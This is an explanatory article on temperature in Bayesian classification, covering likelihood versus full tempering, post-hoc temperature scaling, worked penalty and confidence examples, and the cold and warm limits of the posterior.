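# Tempering the categorical likelihood in Bayesian classification: cold and warm temperatures, penalties for wrong predictions, and calibration

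## Bayesian classification, the categorical likelihood and temperature

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or film reviews, into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian classifier instead averages the predictions of many settings of the weights, and settings that explain the training labels better count for more. Tempering changes how strongly the labels count. It raises probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is a positive number called the temperature, a term from statistical mechanics. T = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference. Researchers call temperatures below 1 cold and temperatures above 1 warm.

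### From logits to a loss

For each input the network produces one real number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and fox. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A distribution like this over a list of outcomes is called categorical. The categorical likelihood is the probability it assigns to the picture's label, which is 0.665 if the label is "cat" and 0.090 if it is "fox".

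Training minimises a loss, usually the cross-entropy −Σ qₖ log pₖ between a target distribution q and the prediction p. A label sets q to 1 for the observed class and 0 for every other class, so the loss is minus the log probability of the observed label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the label is "cat", 1.41 if it is "dog" and 2.41 if it is "fox", using natural logarithms. The probabilities of independent labels multiply, so their logarithms add, and the weights that minimise the total cross-entropy over a training set are the ones that make the observed labels most probable.

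### Prior, likelihood, posterior and posterior predictive

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before any label is known. As a toy example, suppose a network has a single weight w, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. The training set is one picture labeled "cat", for which the network's logits are w for "cat" and 0 for "dog".

| Weight w | Prior | Likelihood of "cat" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
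|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.183 | 0.366 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.5. Dividing each by that sum gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after the label has come in. With θ for all the weights together and D for the training data, the general rule is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

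where ∝ means "proportional to" and the product runs over the training examples. To predict the label of a second copy of the picture, the Bayesian classifier averages the three probabilities of "cat" with the posterior as weights: 0.134 × 0.269 + 0.500 × 0.500 + 0.366 × 0.731 = 0.553. That average is the posterior predictive. Before the label arrived it stood at 0.5.

A real network has too many weights for us to compute the sum, or the integral that replaces it, exactly. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) uses a common approximation: it draws N settings of the weights from the posterior and takes the plain mean of their predictions. The usual prior is an independent Gaussian for every weight, with mean 0 and one shared variance s².

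### Aleatoric uncertainty, and what regression has that classification lacks

A prediction of 0.5 can reflect epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which weights are right, and more data shrinks it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from sources such as label noise, and more data would not remove it. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with little confidence because she has few data. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating groups of classifiers, illustrates the two kinds with a patient who sees several doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if all the doctors say the case is too unclear to diagnose, and epistemic if they give contradictory diagnoses.

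More data fails to remove this noise only when the set of inputs stays the same. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Some houses with the same price and floor area will sell in that time and others won't. More sales records of the same kind won't reduce this noise, but adding the location will. In image classification, the noise comes largely from people. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that humans supply many of the labels, some tasks are ambiguous, and humans make mistakes.

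In regression, where the target is a number, the modeller can state how much noise to expect. The standard model says that the observation y is Gaussian around the prediction μ with variance σ², so the loss on one point is (y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a term that does not depend on μ. For an error of 1, the first term is 0.5 if σ² = 1 and 50 if σ² = 0.01. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) fits the same data with each of these variances, using a Gaussian process, a regression method that puts a prior directly on functions. With the larger variance, the fitted curve misses many points and the model attributes the gaps to noise. With the smaller variance, the curve runs through the data.

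The categorical likelihood has no parameter like the Gaussian likelihood's σ² with which the modeller can specify beforehand how noisy the labels are. The network can still express aleatoric uncertainty in its outputs, for example by giving probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for an ambiguous picture. But if a few training points sit on the wrong side of an otherwise simple boundary between two classes, the right model depends on the label noise. Someone who knows that the labels are noisy would keep the simple boundary, while someone who knows that they are clean would want a boundary that bends around those points. Kapoor and colleagues point out that in practice both people might use the same Bayesian network, with the same prior and likelihood, so at least one of them gets a poor model.

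Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power 1/T gives, up to a constant, another Gaussian with variance Tσ², so changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the noise variance. The categorical likelihood has no parameter that could absorb the power in this way.

### Three places for a temperature

Likelihood tempering puts the power on the likelihood and leaves the prior alone:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^(1/T)

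At T = 1/2 the toy network's likelihoods are squared, to 0.072, 0.250 and 0.534. The posterior becomes 0.065, 0.452 and 0.483, and the posterior predictive for "cat" rises from 0.553 to 0.596. Two copies of the same labelled picture would have the same effect. The squared values no longer form a distribution over classes. At w = 1, for example, "cat" gets 0.534 and "dog" gets 0.072, which sum to 0.607. The posterior over weights is still a valid distribution. A categorical probability never exceeds 1, so the constant that normalises the tempered posterior is always finite in classification, as Zhang (2024) observes in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*.

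Full tempering puts the power on prior and likelihood together:

p(θ | D) ∝ [ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ]^(1/T) = exp(−U(θ)/T)

Here U(θ), the posterior energy, is the total cross-entropy minus the log of the prior. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) uses this form and introduced the term "cold posterior effect" for the finding that held-out predictions are best at some T below 1. In the toy network, T = 1/2 now squares the prior as well as the likelihood, which after normalising changes the prior from 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 to 0.167, 0.667, 0.167. The posterior predictive for "cat" is 0.566, compared with 0.596 at the same temperature when only the likelihood is squared.

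Post-hoc temperature scaling leaves the posterior and the weights untouched. It divides the logits of a finished classifier by a number τ and then applies softmax:

p = softmax(z/τ)

Dividing the logits by τ is meant to improve calibration. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than that frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They choose the τ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy, on data held out from training. With τ = 2, the probabilities for logits 2, 1 and 0 change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too.

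Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that dividing logits by τ is the same as raising the class probabilities to the power 1/τ and renormalizing, so the method also works on a classifier whose logits are unavailable. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test the calibration of two-class predictions.

With a Bayesian classifier, we must also choose whether to scale before or after averaging over the posterior. At τ = 1/2, the toy network's original posterior predictive of 0.553 becomes 0.606 if we average first and then divide the log probabilities by τ, and 0.588 if we divide by τ separately for each weight and then average. Heiss and colleagues call these two orders "pool-then-calibrate" and "calibrate-then-pool", respectively.

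Likelihood tempering differs from applying temperature scaling during training because it does not renormalise the probabilities over the classes. Suppose a coin has come up heads once, and we compare the hypotheses that the probability of heads is 0.9 and that it is 0.6. At T = 0.1 the tempered likelihoods are 0.9¹⁰ and 0.6¹⁰, a ratio of about 58 in favour of 0.9. Renormalising over heads and tails changes the two values to almost exactly 1 and 0.983, which reduces the ratio to about 1.02. The single coin flip example comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who call the renormalised version the smoothed softmax likelihood and distinguish it from tempering.

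Papers use "temperature" for all of these, and their symbols and adjectives don't make clear which one is meant. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, uses "cold" for a power on the whole posterior and "tempered" for a power on the likelihood. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the same distinction and call the likelihood-only version "posterior tempering". But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) uses "cold posterior" when only the log-likelihood is rescaled.

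| Work | What the number acts on | Symbol | Sharper when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues | whole posterior | T | T below 1 |
| Aitchison | likelihood | λ, equal to T | λ below 1 |
| Zhang | likelihood | λ, equal to 1/T | λ above 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | logits after training | T, here τ | T below 1 |
| Mattei and Loureiro | logits after training | β, equal to 1/τ | β above 1 |

The two opposite uses of λ are the easiest to confuse. Aitchison's λ comes from variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by maximising the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty for differing from the prior. Practitioners often multiply this penalty by λ < 1. Dividing the whole objective by λ restores the penalty to full strength and multiplies the log-likelihood by 1/λ, without changing which distribution is optimal. Down-weighting the penalty is therefore likelihood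 tempering at T = λ, whether or not the paper mentions temperature.

### When full tempering and likelihood tempering coincide

For the usual Gaussian prior there is an exact conversion. With variance s², the log prior of one weight is −θ²/(2s²) plus a constant. Full tempering multiplies it by 1/T:

(1/T) · (−θ²/(2s²)) = −θ²/(2·T·s²)

The right-hand side is the log density of a Gaussian with variance T·s². So, at the same T, full tempering with prior variance s² gives the same posterior as likelihood tempering with prior variance T·s². Aitchison derives the relation this way, and both Wenzel and colleagues and Marek and colleagues note the rescaled variance.

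Full tempering at T = 0.01 with a prior variance of 1 is equivalent to likelihood tempering at T = 0.01 with a prior variance of 0.01. For a fully tempered sampler to match likelihood tempering with a prior variance of 1, its prior variance must be set to 100. Two papers that both report T = 0.01 may therefore have used priors whose effective variances differ by a factor of 100. Lowering T under full tempering tightens the prior as well as the likelihood.

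Raising a Laplace prior, whose log density falls linearly on either side of zero, to the power 1/T keeps its shape and multiplies its scale by T. A Student-t prior with ν degrees of freedom becomes one with (ν + 1)/T − 1. The Cauchy distribution is the case ν = 1, so at T = 1/2 it becomes a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance, unlike the Cauchy. Kapoor and colleagues prove that for T ≤ 1 any proper prior with a bounded density remains proper after it is raised to this power and renormalised. Their proof divides the density by its upper bound, so that it lies between 0 and 1, where raising it to a power of 1 or more cannot increase it. The result does not extend to T > 1. At T = 2, for example, the tails of the Cauchy density fall only as fast as 1/|θ|, and the area under them is infinite.

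## Computing the penalty for a wrong prediction at a given temperature

Suppose a setting of the weights gives probability p to the true label of a training picture. Under likelihood tempering, that picture multiplies the posterior density of those weights by p^(1/T). Minus the logarithm of this factor is the penalty:

penalty = −(1/T) · log p

At T = 1 this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Any other temperature multiplies that loss by 1/T.

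| Probability given to the true label | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 2.30 | 0.230 |
| 0.01 | 46.1 | 4.61 | 0.461 |

Exponentiating the penalty gives the factor by which it lowers the posterior density. For weights that assign the true label a probability of 0.01, that factor is 100 at T = 1, 10²⁰ at T = 0.1, and only 1.6 at T = 10.

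The likelihood affects the posterior only through ratios between models, because the normalising constant is the same for all of them. Suppose one model gave the true label probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.1. The evidence ratio in favour of the first is (0.9/0.1)^(1/T), which is 9 at T = 1, about 3.5 billion at T = 0.1 and about 1.25 at T = 10. Suppose also that the prior favoured the second model by 1,000 to 1. After one label at T = 1, the second model still leads by 111 to 1, and it takes four such labels in total to put the first model ahead. At T = 10 it takes 32 labels. At T = 0.1 a single label puts the first model ahead by about 3.5 million to 1.

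### The ranking by likelihood stays the same

Cooling the likelihood multiplies the penalties for good and wrong predictions by the same factor. At every temperature, the penalty for predicting the true label with probability 0.1 is about 22 times the penalty for predicting it with probability 0.9. Marek and colleagues write that a cold likelihood "penalizes wrong predictions heavily", which is true relative to the prior, because likelihood tempering leaves the prior unchanged.

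Suppose there are two classes and three training pictures. Model A assigns the true labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and model B assigns each of them a probability of 0.5.

| | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total penalty of model A | 25.1 | 2.51 | 0.251 |
| Total penalty of model B | 20.8 | 2.08 | 0.208 |
| Evidence ratio in favour of B | 77 | 1.54 | 1.04 |

Model B has the higher likelihood in every column, since multiplying two totals by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. The weights that maximise the likelihood are therefore the same at every temperature.

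### The weight of the labels against the prior

Tempering changes how far the labels can move the posterior away from the prior. The toy network from the previous section has one weight w, which can be −1, 0 or 1, and one training picture labelled "cat". The likelihood is highest at w = 1 at every temperature.

| | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 1 | Predictive probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
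| Posterior, T = 10 | 0.236 | 0.503 | 0.261 | 0.506 |
| Posterior, T = 1 | 0.134 | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.553 |
| Posterior, T = 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.721 |

At T = 10 the posterior is close to the prior. At T = 0.1 it puts nearly all its mass on w = 1. The last column cannot go above 0.731, because none of the three weights gives "cat" a higher probability.

*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) notes that the derivative of a posterior average with respect to β, where β = 1/T, equals the posterior covariance between the averaged quantity and the log-likelihood. In the toy network at T = 1, the covariance between the probability of "cat" and its logarithm is 0.048, so a small increase in β raises the predictive probability by about 0.048 times that increase. Going from β = 1 to β = 2 raises it by 0.043, from 0.553 to 0.596.

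If the averaged quantity is the log-likelihood, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. So with a fixed prior and exact inference, lowering T never worsens the posterior's average log-likelihood on the training labels. This guarantee does not extend to new pictures.

### The spread of the posterior

With many labels and a well-behaved model, the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (2023) cites an earlier result that raising the likelihood to a power α leaves the mean of this limiting Gaussian unchanged and divides its variance by α. Here α is 1/T, so the standard deviation is multiplied by √T, and at T = 0.01 it is a tenth of its value at T = 1.

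Full tempering also narrows the posterior when T is below 1, but it does not give the labels more weight relative to the prior. It multiplies the log prior and the log-likelihood by the same 1/T, so the most probable weights do not change. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior, Kapoor and colleagues show that full tempering keeps the posterior mean and multiplies the covariance by T, while likelihood tempering also changes the mean.

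A small example has one weight with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation of 1 with noise variance 1. The ordinary posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. At T = 0.1, likelihood tempering gives mean 0.909 and variance 0.091, and full tempering gives mean 0.5 and variance 0.05.

### Each label counts 1/T times

Multiplying a label's penalty by 1/T is equivalent to counting the label 1/T times. At T = 0.1, each label counts as ten independent copies, and at T = 10, ten labels together count as one.

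With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, the ordinary predictive probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Tempering at temperature T replaces h with h/T and n with n/T.

| Flips | T = 10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 flip | 0.524 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| 70 heads in 100 flips | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 flips | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

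The temperature largely determines the prediction after one flip but makes almost no difference after a thousand. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. If the posterior concentrates around a single best parameter value as the sample grows, the effect of the temperature on predictions vanishes, even if the model is wrong. They also simulated 1,000 datasets from a Gaussian with unknown mean and varied the power on the likelihood from 0.01 to 100. Once the sample was moderately large, the prediction error was essentially flat across a wide range of powers.

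McLatchie and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover Bayesian neural networks. Very different weights can produce the same predictions, so the posterior need not concentrate around one setting of the weights. A network also resembles the first row of the table more than the last in that each training picture usually has a single label. Similar pictures share information through the weights, but how much depends on the network and the prior.

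The main complaint against cold temperatures is that they count labels more than once. Wenzel and colleagues point out that full tempering at T below 1 is equivalent to replicating the dataset 1/T times and rescaling the prior, which in their view gives "too strong evidence to individual models". *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) replies that a similar objection applies to empirical Bayes, a widely accepted method that uses the training data to set the prior and again in the likelihood. This comparison shows that Bayesians already tolerate some reuse of data, but not that the reuse is harmless. The same paper notes that empirical Bayes can produce miscalibrated predictions.

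The equivalence also means that a counting error in the code has the same effect as changing the temperature. Samplers for large networks estimate the total loss by computing it on a small batch of examples and scaling it up to the size of the training set. If the code uses a training-set size that is five times too large, it tempers the likelihood at T = 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found cases like this in earlier work. Heek and Kalchbrenner had a temperature of 1/5 because they counted the data five times, which was approximately justified because they used altered copies of each image. Li and colleagues had T = 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, because of an implementation mistake. With 50,000 images, that temperature counts each label about 224 times.

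### From label counts to confidence

Kapoor and colleagues use the label count to estimate how confident a classifier will be about its own training data. Their derivation uses the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over vectors of class probabilities. It has one positive number per class, called a concentration, and its density is

Dir(α₁, …, α_C)(f) ∝ f₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · f_C^(α_C − 1)

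where f is the vector of class probabilities and C is the number of classes. If every concentration is 1, all the exponents are 0 and the density is uniform. The mean of each class probability is its concentration divided by the sum of all the concentrations.

Consider a single training picture with label y. Its tempered likelihood is f_y^(1/T). To write this as a Dirichlet density, the exponent α_y − 1 must equal 1/T, and all the other exponents must equal 0. So the concentration of the observed class is 1 + 1/T, and the concentration of every other class is 1:

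f_y^(1/T) ∝ Dir(1, …, 1 + 1/T, …, 1)(f)

With a uniform prior over f, this is also the posterior for that picture. The prior contributes 1 to each class and the label contributes 1/T to its own class. The mean probability of the true class is then

(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T) = (T + 1) / (CT + 1)

| | T = 10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | 0.109 | 0.182 | 0.550 | 0.918 |
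| C = 100 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.505 |

With 100 classes, ordinary Bayes gives the correct label of a training picture an average probability of about 2%. A hundred classes start with a total concentration of 100, and a single label adds only 1 to that. This is why the same temperature produces much lower confidence with more classes. Solving the formula for T gives the temperature at which the mean reaches a chosen value m:

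T = (1 − m) / (mC − 1)

For a mean of 0.9, this is T = 0.0125 with 10 classes and about T = 0.0011 with 100.

The Dirichlet distribution also gives the spread around the mean. With two classes, the probability that f_y is below v is v^(1 + 1/T). The chance that the true class has a probability above 0.9 is therefore 11% at T = 10, 19% at T = 1 and 69% at T = 0.1.

### What the uniform prior leaves out

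These numbers come from a formula with a separate, uniform prior for each picture. In a real network, the prior is on the weights, and it implies a joint distribution over the predictions for all the pictures. Kapoor and colleagues say that the network's posterior may therefore be more or less confident than the formula suggests, and that researchers understand this implied distribution poorly. So the table shows the direction in which changing the temperature or the number of classes moves confidence, but it does not predict the confidence of a particular network.

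For a single isolated picture, a suitable prior on the weights can do the same job as a cold temperature, though not necessarily in general. Weights with a larger variance produce larger logits, which make the predictions more confident. If the prior already implies that some class has a probability near 1, one label is enough to show which class it is.

Marek and colleagues tested the idea by applying ResNet20, a 20-layer image-recognition network, to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first drew weights from Normal priors of different scales, without training, and measured the average confidence of the predictions. Confidence was near 10%, the minimum for ten classes, when the scale was close to zero, and rose steadily with the scale.

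They then sampled the posterior for all 240 combinations of 15 prior scales and 16 temperatures. For each combination they drew 16 sets of weights from separate random starting points, with 1,000 passes through the training data per set. The scale of the prior had almost no effect on the confidence of the posterior. At T = 1 confidence was low at every scale, while at cold temperatures it could reach 99% even when samples from the prior had a confidence near 10%.

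The cold runs in this experiment used full tempering, which tightens a Gaussian prior as T falls. Confidence rose despite the tighter prior, which suggests that the extra weight on the labels was responsible. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues tried Gaussian priors of various scales at T = 1 with a ResNet-18, a related network, and none matched the accuracy of a cold model.

Marek and colleagues augmented their training data with randomly flipped and cropped images. Augmentation applied in the usual way makes each label count for less, so it probably accounts for some of the low confidence at T = 1. They also used their least precise sampling settings for this experiment because it needed many posteriors.

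Cheng and colleagues left out augmentation and varied the shape of the prior instead of its scale. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image datasets at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. For a given dataset and inference method, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped. But Cheng and colleagues kept the scales fixed and used approximations to the posterior that need little compute. They also cite earlier work by Fortuin and colleagues in which heavy-tailed priors improved predictions with a sampler that needs more compute. The evidence that the shape of the prior doesn't matter is therefore weaker than the evidence about the scale of a Normal prior.

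### Raising to a power compared with dividing the logits

Likelihood tempering is easy to confuse in code with its renormalised counterpart from the previous section. During training, likelihood tempering multiplies the cross-entropy by 1/T after computing it, while the renormalised version divides the logits by T first. The two agree at T = 1.

At T = 0.5, tempering squares each predicted probability, so predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 for two classes become 0.64 and 0.04. These sum to 0.68 instead of 1, which Wenzel and colleagues hold against tempering. Dividing by the sum gives 0.94 and 0.06. The penalties with and without this division are quite different.

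| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label had 0.8, power only | 0.446 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| True label had 0.8, renormalised | 0.061 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| True label had 0.2, power only | 3.22 | 1.61 | 0.805 |
| True label had 0.2, renormalised | 2.83 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

When the prediction favours the true label, cooling raises the penalty under the power and lowers it under the renormalised softmax. The difference between the two penalties is the logarithm of the sum of the powers:

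renormalised penalty = −(1/T) · log p_y + log Σₖ pₖ^(1/T)

The last term depends on the prediction, so it differs between models and can change their ranking. In the earlier example with three pictures, model B had the higher likelihood at every temperature. With renormalisation at T = 10, the probabilities that model A gives the true labels become 0.555, 0.555 and 0.445, and their product is 0.137. Model B still gives each true label 0.5, for a product of 0.125, so model A now has the higher likelihood.

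Renormalising also limits the evidence a single label can provide, as the coin flip in the previous section showed for two hypotheses. With a uniform prior over all coins and no renormalisation, the predictive probability of heads after one head approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Renormalising keeps it from exceeding 0.75, because the posterior flattens out over the coins that favour heads.

The renormalised version has the advantage that the training labels can help to set its temperature. Hamilton, Shelhamer and Freeman (2020), in *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should Be a Likelihood*, fit the temperature together with the weights. Their τ multiplies the logits, so it corresponds to 1/T. The derivative of the loss with respect to τ is the average logit under the prediction minus the logit of the true class. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 at τ = 1, the average is 1.575. If the first class is the true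 one, the derivative is −0.425, and gradient descent sharpens the predictions. If the second class is the true one, the derivative is 0.575, and gradient descent softens them.

When the likelihood is raised to the power 1/T without renormalising, the penalty is −(1/T) log p_y. Its derivative with respect to 1/T is −log p_y, which is never negative, so minimising the training loss over T would push 1/T to zero, where the labels have no effect. T therefore has to be chosen some other way.

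### The gradients of the two losses

Training and sampling methods follow the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows how each version affects learning. The log probability of the true class is z_y − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Differentiating it gives the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logit of class k:

power: (pₖ − 1[k = y]) / T

renormalised: (p̃ₖ − 1[k = y]) / T

Here 1[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, p is the ordinary softmax prediction, and p̃ is the softmax prediction after dividing the logits by T. A gradient descent step raises the logit of the true class in proportion to (1 − p_y)/T in the first case and (1 − p̃_y)/T in the second. The table gives these amounts for two classes, with T = 0.1 for both tempered versions.

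| Current probability of the true label | Untempered | Power | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.000000003 |

The power multiplies the ordinary gradient by ten in every row. The renormalised loss has an equally strong gradient when the prediction is wrong, but the gradient almost disappears once the true label is slightly ahead. Training with it at a cold temperature therefore does little to raise the probability of the true label from 0.6 to 0.9. At warm temperatures, the renormalised loss pushes confident predictions higher more strongly than the power does. With T = 10 and a current probability of 0.9, the gradient is 0.045 for the renormalised loss and 0.01 for the power.

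For most networks, dividing the logits by T during training is equivalent to changing the prior on the last layer. This layer is linear in a typical classifier, so dividing its outputs by T is the same as dividing its weights by T. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s, the rescaled weights have one with standard deviation s/T. The renormalised loss at T = 0.1 is therefore the ordinary loss with a last-layer prior ten times as wide.

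Marek and colleagues varied the scale for the whole network, not just the last layer, but their result suggests that a change like this would do little for posterior confidence. In a direct test, Kapoor and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both versions over a range of temperatures. Consistent with this, the renormalised softmax did not outperform the tempered likelihood at any temperature, and it did not remove the cold posterior effect.

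## What happens as the temperature goes to zero or to infinity

Tempering multiplies the log-likelihood of every label by 1/T, which grows without limit as T goes to zero and shrinks to zero as T goes to infinity. The limits are simpler for the predicted probability of one label than for the weights, where they depend on whether the temperature also acts on the prior.

### The cold limit for one label

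Take two classes and one labelled picture, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the two-class formula from the previous section gives the probability that p is at most z:

F(z) = z^(1 + 1/T)

Marek and colleagues use this formula to find the limit. If z is below 1, raising it to an ever larger power sends it to 0, and if z is 1, F(z) is 1 at every temperature. The limit is therefore 0 below z = 1 and 1 at z = 1, which describes a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its mass at z = 1. Marek and colleagues also prove that a prior favouring confident predictions has the same limit when combined with the ordinary likelihood.

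The mass below 0.9 falls from 0.31 at T = 0.1 to about 0.00002 at T = 0.01. For small T, the gap 1 − p is roughly exponential with mean T, because the chance that it exceeds xT is (1 − xT)^(1 + 1/T), which tends to exp(−x) as T goes to zero. 95% of the mass lies above 0.9 at T = 0.036 and above 0.99 at T = 0.0034.

The delta is at 1 only because the picture has a single label. Suppose ten people label it, and seven choose "cat" and three choose "dog". If p is the probability of "cat", the tempered likelihood is p^(7/T) · (1 − p)^(3/T), which peaks at p = 0.7 at every temperature. As T goes to zero, the likelihood approaches a delta at 0.7. It narrows more slowly than with a single label, because the peak is now inside the interval instead of at its end, and the spread around it shrinks as √T instead of T.

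### More classes need colder temperatures

With C classes, the probability left over for the wrong labels can split among C − 1 of them. The number of ways to split it, measured as a volume, is proportional to (1 − p)^(C − 2). If all vectors of class probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the density of p becomes

density(p) ∝ p^(1/T) · (1 − p)^(C − 2)

This is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 1/T and C − 1. For C = 2 the second factor disappears, and the probability that p is at most z is again z^(1 + 1/T).

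The limit is still a delta at 1, but the extra factor pulls p down until the temperature is low enough to overcome it. At T = 0.01, the mass below 0.9 is 0.00002 with two classes and 0.23 with ten. By the previous section's formula for the mean, the average gap between p and 1 is about (C − 1)·T when that product is small. A mean of 0.99 therefore requires T of about 0.001 for 10 classes and about 0.00001 for 1,000. At T = 0.01, the mean probability of the true label with 1,000 classes is only 0.092.

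In the warm limit, the exponent 1/T goes to 0, the label no longer has any effect, and the mean of p falls to 1/C, even though individual plausible models can still make confident predictions. With two classes, for example, p becomes uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean of 0.5 averages over confident predictions in both directions.

### Full tempering keeps the mode and shrinks the spread

Full tempering gives the weights θ a density proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T), where U is the total cross-entropy minus the log prior. The most probable weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) point, minimize U, so they are the same at every temperature.

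Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, gives a short proof that the mass collects where U is lowest. Shift U so that its minimum is 0, and consider all weights where U is at least ε. The proof has three steps:

1. For these weights, exp(−U/T) is at most exp(−2ε/(3T)) · exp(−U/(3T)).
2. The integral of exp(−U/T) over all weights is at least V · exp(−ε/(3T)), where V is the volume of the region with U below ε/3.
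3. Dividing the two shows that, once T is below 1/3, the share of the mass with U above ε is at most a constant times exp(−ε/(3T)), which goes to 0.

The constant contains 1/V and can be very large when there are many weights. For a Gaussian posterior with d weights, U exceeds its minimum by d·T/2 on average, so a temperature that is cold for one weight may not be cold for a whole network. With 100,000 weights, the average excess is 50,000 at T = 1, 500 at T = 0.01 and 5 at T = 0.0001.

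The width of the distribution shrinks as √T if U curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. In flatter directions, the width shrinks more slowly. If U rises as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, Bras's result gives a width proportional to T^(1/4), so at T = 0.0001 the width is about 0.1 in such a direction and 0.01 in one where it shrinks as √T.

When several separate points tie for the lowest U, the zero-temperature limit puts a point mass on each. Bras cites a 1980 theorem by Hwang that each point's share of the probability is proportional to det(H)^(−1/2), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of U at that point, so flatter minima get more. For a model with one weight and two minima with curvatures of 1 and 100, the shares are 0.91 and 0.09. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) also proves this formula.

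An exact tie is a special case. Suppose the sharper minimum is lower by 0.1. The flatter one still has about 9 times the sharper one's mass at T = 1, but only 0.0005 times its mass at T = 0.01. Below T = 0.043, the sharper minimum has more mass because its depth outweighs the other's flatness.

### Sampling turns into training an ensemble

Wenzel and colleagues draw weights from the posterior with a method that resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step updates a momentum m and then the weights:

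m ← (1 − hγ)·m − h·∇U(θ) + √(2γhT) · (random normal noise)

θ ← θ + h·m

Here h is the step size, γ is a friction constant, and the gradient ∇U is estimated from small batches of data. The temperature appears only in the noise term, which vanishes at T = 0. With a constant step size and no rescaling of the weights, the algorithm is then stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a standard way to train networks. The only remaining randomness comes from the starting weights and the choice of batches.

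Marek and colleagues start every sample from separate random weights, so at T = 0 their procedure becomes a deep ensemble, a set of independently trained networks whose predictions are averaged. They describe the cold posterior as approaching a deep ensemble with point masses at the posterior modes.

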